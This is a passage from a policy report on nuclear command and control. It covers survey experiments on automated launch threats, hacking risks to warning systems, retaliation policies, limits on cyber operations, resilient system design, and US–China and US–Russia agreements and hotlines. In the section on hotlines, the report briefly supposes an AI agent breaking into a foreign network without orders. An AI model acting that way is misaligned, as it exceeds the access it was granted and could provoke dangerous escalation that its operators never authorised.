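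A more aggressive use of the same idea is to automate nuclear launch so that threats are more believable. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. A computer won't hold back for that reason unless it is programmed to. Switching on an automatic launch system is like a driver in a game of chicken throwing the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it. In *Delegating Destruction* (2026), the political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested whether people find such a threat more convincing.

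The experiment is set in 2030, after Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that the alliance is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, Putin controls the launch. In the other, he announces that AI will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect NATO missiles or aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order, and in the second, the automatic system is switched on.

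Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment three times. In September 2023 they randomly gave one version to each of 800 British citizens. In February 2024 they repeated it with about 1,060 others, but removed a sentence stating that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision, because that sentence might have exaggerated the effect. In October 2024 they surveyed 117 members of the British Parliament and, because the group was so small, showed each MP both versions in random order.

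| Effect of automating the threat | 800 citizens | About 1,060 citizens | 117 MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia seemed more likely to carry it out | Yes, by about 12 points | Yes | No, about 39% either way |
| Less support for using force against the Russian troops | Yes | Not statistically significant | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Accidental nuclear use seemed more likely | Yes, by about 13 points | Yes | No significant difference |

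In the first group, 20% strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9% for the ordinary one. Automation made some people more cautious, but support for defying Putin was still between 42% and 47%. It had no significant effect on how threatening Russia seemed or on support for military spending. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected it to raise both, and suggest that any nuclear threat was already so alarming that automation could add little.

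The theory requires the target to find the threat more believable and then back down because of it. Only the first group of citizens clearly did both. The MPs, whose views matter most, became more cautious without thinking a launch any more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs were less sure of their estimates when a machine was in charge, or found it easier to explain a retreat to voters. Both explanations are possible, but the survey didn't test them. The nine-point change amounts to only about ten of the 117 MPs, and some MPs may have guessed what the researchers were looking for after seeing both versions.

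The experiment also assumes away the hardest part of making such a threat, which is proving that the system is on, since a leader could lie about it. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that even a small chance that the claim is true might frighten people. They strongly oppose building these systems but warn that others may be tempted. Russia is the obvious candidate because it has used a semi-automatic system before and has not publicly pledged to keep humans in control.

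### A launch system that hackers can reach

Automatic launch would protect against hackers who want to block a launch order, but it would help hackers who want to cause a launch. Today, a hacker who wanted to trigger a launch with false data would have to fool people as well as sensors, and people have been very cautious about nuclear alarms. With automatic launch, the hacker would have to fool only the sensors and the software. Schwartz and Horowitz mention that a third country or a terrorist group might do this to start a war between its enemies.

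The risk of a mistaken launch depends heavily on what triggers the system. Perimeter's sensors looked for signs of actual nuclear explosions, which would be extremely difficult to fake across a whole country. The system in the experiment would respond to a warning of missiles or aircraft. Such a warning is only data, and faults and forgeries have produced false ones before.

Suppose faults and hackers together create a 2% chance each year of a false warning convincing enough to trigger an automated launch system. If people would reject 19 out of 20 such warnings, the risk of a mistaken launch is 0.1% a year, or about 3% over 30 years. If the system launches every time, the risk over 30 years is about 45%. A government could reduce this risk by switching the system on only in a crisis, as Soviet leaders planned to do with Perimeter, but enemies would try hardest to hack it during a crisis.

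A country threatened by an automated nuclear launch system would want to know whether the system was really on, and the surest way to find out might be to break into it. The owner could easily mistake this for an attempt to disable the system, and might have instructed it to launch if anyone tried. Designers would have to decide in advance what the system should do if it detected tampering. If it shut down, an enemy could disable it with a crude intrusion that was sure to be detected, but if it launched, a crude intrusion or an ordinary fault could start a nuclear war.

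Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that automation might also make it more believable that a state would answer a major cyberattack with nuclear weapons. An automated system would have to recognise the cyberattack and work out who was responsible, which has often taken human investigators weeks or months.

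## What could keep cyberattacks away from nuclear command and control?

Governments can try to protect nuclear command systems by threatening retaliation, limiting their own hacking, designing systems that keep working after a break-in, or making agreements with rivals. Threats are most useful against an open attack in wartime. The other approaches matter more for a hidden intrusion, which the victim might mistake for the start of a nuclear attack.

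### Threatening nuclear retaliation

The United States, Russia and North Korea have all warned that an attack on their nuclear command could lead them to use nuclear weapons. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review*, the Trump administration wrote that it would consider using them only in "extreme circumstances", which could include non-nuclear attacks on American or allied nuclear forces, "their command and control, or warning and attack assessment capabilities". In 2022 the Biden administration wrote more vaguely that nuclear weapons also deter "a narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks", as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review*.

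Russia's published conditions for possible nuclear use include enemy action against important facilities whose loss would disrupt its nuclear response. The wording is almost the same in the 2020 policy, which appears in English in CNA's *Foundations of State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2020), and in the current one, the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024). North Korea went further in a 2022 law, promising to strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its nuclear command system.

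None of these clauses mentions cyberattacks, but all are broad enough to include them. All except North Korea's also leave the government free to do nothing. Russia's 2020 policy was in force when Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar in 2024, but Russia could reasonably have argued that it was still able to retaliate without that radar.

Matteucci advises the United States not to rely on such threats to deter intrusions short of war. A nuclear response to hidden code would be so disproportionate that few intruders would expect it. Hacking the intruder's own nuclear command in return would be dangerous, and milder punishments may not deter anyone. The victim also can't punish an intrusion it hasn't found or can't trace. Naming the systems it is protecting would give away secrets and commit it to act over each one, but rivals may ignore or misunderstand a vague threat.

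In 2018 the Pentagon tried to deal with the problem of tracing attackers by insisting that the United States could identify them. Matteucci instead recommends planning on the assumption that nobody will know immediately who was responsible.

Uncertain attribution also makes a more believable threat more dangerous to innocent countries. Suppose a government that finds an intruder in its command network blames the right country 60% of the time and an innocent one 40% of the time. If it would carry out its nuclear threat one time in 1,000, the guilty country faces a 0.06% chance of a nuclear strike and some innocent country faces a 0.04% chance. If the government makes the threat more believable by raising those odds to one in 100, the two risks rise to 0.6% and 0.4%. The guilty country can avoid its risk by staying out of the network, but an innocent country can't avoid being wrongly blamed.

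Perkovich and colleagues add that threats may encourage the intrusions they are meant to prevent. A rival that fears an American nuclear strike based on a mistaken accusation has more reason to spy on American nuclear networks for early signs of one.

A state attempting a disarming first strike, however, would almost certainly have to follow its cyberattack with missiles, and it couldn't deny launching those. Matteucci accepts that nuclear threats may deter such open attacks. She also thinks a government might deter a specific act in a crisis by warning a particular rival, though she found no example of this working against attacks short of war.

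### Limiting one's own hacking

A government can also reduce the danger on its own by being more careful about which networks it breaks into. In *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, Acton recommends that the US president personally approve any cyber operation that would directly affect another country's nuclear forces or nuclear command system. Planners would have to give the president at least two options, one of which left nuclear systems alone. They are not usually trained to judge how threatening a foreign government would find an operation, so Acton wants analysts who study foreign leaders to take part in the decision.

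Officials may struggle to apply this rule because they can't always tell which operations could affect nuclear systems. Acton also worries that officials will give too little weight to a small chance of disaster when the military benefit is obvious. Suppose a president approves 20 operations a year, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of contributing to a nuclear war. Each decision looks safe on its own, but over ten years the risk adds up to about 2%.

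Requiring the president's approval would also weaken a common form of denial, because a leader who has publicly promised to decide personally on every intrusion into nuclear systems can't easily blame a rogue unit when an intrusion is discovered. Perkovich and colleagues go further and suggest making leaders accountable even for operations they didn't expressly authorise. Such a promise would reassure other countries because it would make operations harder to disown, but leaders might hesitate to make it for the same reason.

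Two rivals could also promise to stay out of each other's nuclear systems, though compliance would be hard to check. Inspectors can count the warheads on a missile, but no government would let foreigners search its intelligence service's computers. Acton concedes that such a promise is "not verifiable in the traditional sense". He thinks it might still be enforceable, because each side would be scanning its own networks and could respond in kind if it found an intruder.

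Scanning would discourage cheating better than it would show that a rival isn't cheating. If defenders have a 20% chance each year of finding an intruder, a rival that keeps one in place for five years has a 67% chance of getting caught. But if the defenders initially think there is a 50% chance that the rival is cheating, finding nothing for a year lowers that only to 44%, and finding nothing for five years lowers it to 25%.

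Acton's method of enforcement, responding in kind, also conflicts with Matteucci's warning that retaliating by hacking an enemy's nuclear command could be dangerously destabilising. The conflict is smaller if responding in kind means only resuming the spying that both sides had given up, but even that might look like preparation for an attack.

Acton's main precedent is the agreement that Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made in 2015 not to steal business secrets by hacking to help their own companies. In 2018 an American counterintelligence agency judged that there was less Chinese hacking than before the agreement, and Acton concludes that China had largely stopped hacking for commercial gain. The agreement may not be the only cause, since the security company FireEye reported that Chinese break-ins had been falling since mid-2014. Information about a rival's nuclear weapons is also worth more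 to a government than a company's designs. But, as Acton points out, both sides have a particularly strong incentive to keep a promise that helps prevent nuclear war.

Perkovich and colleagues considered three ways to make a promise not to intrude more precise:

| Version of the promise | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Both sides agree on a general description of the systems that are off limits | They have to agree on which shared systems count |
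| Each side gives the other a list of its own protected systems | The list could help an enemy choose targets |
| Neither side gives a list, but each tells the other when it finds an intruder, who must leave or explain | The victim reveals what it can detect |

Any of these promises could apply only in peacetime. Chinese experts generally welcomed them, while American experts mostly thought them unwise or impractical. The Americans assumed that China would start any war, and didn't want to give up ways of stopping it from using its missiles. They also doubted that China would keep its word. Chinese experts saw China as weaker in cyberspace, and so as having less to give up.

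The two groups swapped positions on a promise to control third parties, such as hackers who work from a country's territory or use tools it developed. The Americans favoured it, but the Chinese experts doubted it was feasible in the political climate. Each side preferred the promise that would restrict the other more, which suggests an agreement would have to include both promises.

A narrower promise might be easier to make. Perkovich and colleagues suggest the two countries could agree not to feed false data into satellites that matter for nuclear warning, but still allow jamming. This would prohibit the type of attack Schneider fears most, and neither side would have to say where its nuclear command system begins and ends.

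### Designing systems that survive an intrusion

A state can improve the design of its own command system without relying on a rival's honesty. Matteucci wants the American system to keep working after intruders get in. If protecting everything costs too much, she would concentrate on a "thin line" of the most important systems. She also recommends one chief engineer for the whole system and permanent teams that try to break into it. The Pentagon's thinking has been slow to change. According to Matteucci, its 2020 handbook on nuclear matters described cyberattacks as a threat to nuclear command, but the chapter on surviving attacks covered only nuclear explosions and the resulting electromagnetic pulses.

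Lindsay recommends isolating critical systems, using simpler software where possible, providing several ways to communicate, and using different software in different places. Varying the software protects the system as a whole, but may make it easier to break into at least one part. Suppose a country has five command posts, and hackers have a 10% chance each year of breaking into any given type of software.

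| Software in the five posts | Chance that hackers get into all five | Chance that they get into at least one |
|---|---|---|
| The same in every post | 10% | 10% |
| Different in every post | 0.001% | 41% |

A government that mainly fears a disarming strike should therefore want variety in its systems. Variety could make matters worse for a government that worries more about finding an intruder during a crisis and misjudging the intruder's purpose. Governments could limit this risk by varying only the few systems that a launch order depends on.

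Separate networks for nuclear and conventional forces would make accidental intrusions into nuclear systems less likely. But the government would have to pay for two sets of satellites, radars and cables. If it saved money by giving the nuclear network only a few hubs, it would make a first strike more tempting.

Backups that don't use computers are the hardest for a hacker to reach, but they can weaken control over the weapons. Acton warns that sending a launch order without electronic communications may mean giving launch authority to a relatively large number of junior officers. Governments might also remove the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use, fearing that hackers could jam them shut. Either change would make a retaliatory order more likely to get through, but would also make an unauthorised launch more likely.

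Acton also suggests that militaries consider whether they need to track their own mobile weapons after they leave their bases. When an American missile submarine is on patrol, only its crew knows where it is, so no hacker can steal its location from a computer on land. Doing the same with missile trucks would cost little, but commanders would find it harder to notice a crew acting without orders.

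NTI wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out fail-safe reviews, which are regular, independent examinations of how accidents, mistakes or unauthorised people could cause nuclear use. It argues that AI makes these reviews more urgent, because earlier ones may have assumed that systems behave largely as designed and can be tested adequately. It adds that advanced AI developers generally don't understand nuclear operations and many nuclear officials don't understand advanced AI, so a useful review would need both groups.

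The main limitation of these reviews is secrecy, which has left outsiders disputing what the 2011 American missile review found. Reviews can make a country safer even if its rivals never read them, because officials can fix the faults they uncover. Governments would reveal little by publishing that a review took place and who carried it out.

Giving leaders more time to decide would make every kind of false warning less dangerous. Some advocates propose taking land-based missiles off alert, so that crews would need hours or days to prepare them for launch. The Pentagon rejected this in 2018. It argued that the change would make the missiles vulnerable to a first strike and force the United States to rush them back to readiness in a crisis, which could alarm an enemy. It also said that keeping missiles ready gives the president the most time to decide.

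The Pentagon's case against taking missiles off alert is strong, but the United States could keep them ready and still plan not to launch them on a warning alone. It would risk losing most of its roughly 400 missiles in silos. The submarines at sea carry several hundred warheads and would probably survive, so the president could wait for proof of an attack. The same policy would be harder for a country with fewer submarines or less confidence in them.

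Russia seems to be moving in the opposite direction. Its 2020 policy made nuclear use possible after "reliable" data about a ballistic missile attack, and the 2024 version added reliable data about a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones that cross the border. Both conditions depend on data that a hacker might try to falsify.

Protective measures would discourage attackers more if attackers knew about them. Lindsay wants governments to advertise that their command systems would work even when damaged, which he admits is politically difficult. Rivals may also see the improvements as a threat. A Chinese participant in the Carnegie project said China would welcome isolation, backup systems and safer supply chains, but would object to measures that reduced the other side's nuclear capability. Many Chinese experts see American modernisation as preparation for a first strike, so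 announcements about backup power supplies would probably reassure them more than announcements about faster launch systems.

### Agreements and hotlines

The agreements that bear on nuclear command say very little about cyberattacks. The table lists the most relevant ones.

| Agreement | What states committed to | Does it cover cyberattacks on nuclear command? |
|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents, 1971 | Telling each other immediately about signs of interference with missile warning systems that could lead to nuclear war | Yes, but it requires notice and doesn't ban the interference |
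| New START, 2011–2026 | Not interfering with the satellites and other equipment used to verify the treaty | Only attacks on that equipment |
| US–China statement, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| UN General Assembly resolution, late 2025 | Nothing binding, but it asks nuclear-armed states to keep humans in control of command systems that use AI | No |
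| US–China channel on AI, announced September 2026 | Communicating about AI incidents | Perhaps, if an AI agent caused the incident |

New START, which limited US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, banned interference with the satellites used to verify compliance. The ban didn't specify a method, so hacking one of those satellites would arguably have broken it. But it didn't cover satellites that only warned of attacks or carried launch orders. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The 1971 agreement, which requires the two countries to tell each other about signs of interference with their warning systems, has no end date. But a government that found signs of hacking might not want to tell the country it suspected.

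The more recent commitments concern a state's control over its own machines. China could keep its promise that humans will decide whether to use nuclear weapons while hacking into American warning systems, and the United States could do the same to China. The UN resolution is also weak because the United States and Russia voted against it, although more than 100 countries voted for it.

The United States announced the AI channel after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, along with what it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement referred to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The channel could be useful if an AI agent broke into a foreign network without orders, because its owner could report the mistake before the victim found it. A government whose hackers had broken in deliberately would have much less reason to use it.

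A hotline also works only if the other side answers. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A denial by telephone is also no more convincing than a public one if the caller would deny the intrusion whether or not their country was responsible.

A private channel can also help the victim judge who is responsible. Under the version of a no-intrusion promise that requires no list of systems, the victim complains privately and the intruder is expected to leave. The victim can then watch its own network. If the intruder disappears soon after the complaint, that is some evidence that the accused government controlled it and is willing to back down. The government can still deny everything in public. The intruder may only have hidden itself better, so the victim would have to keep looking. If the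 accused government had nothing to do with the intrusion, it could help identify the culprit.

Perkovich and colleagues also suggest an interim step that requires neither side to admit anything. Senior leaders could privately tell each other that they would treat any interference with nuclear command as a grave threat, and that they understand the other side would too. This would force the agencies involved to explain the danger to their own leaders before a crisis.

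Acton defends such modest steps by pointing to the Cold War. After the Cuban missile crisis the superpowers set up a hotline, and about 25 years later their inspectors were visiting each other's missile bases. He acknowledges that this progress also took political change in the Soviet Union, and that his own proposals almost certainly fall far short of what the danger requires.
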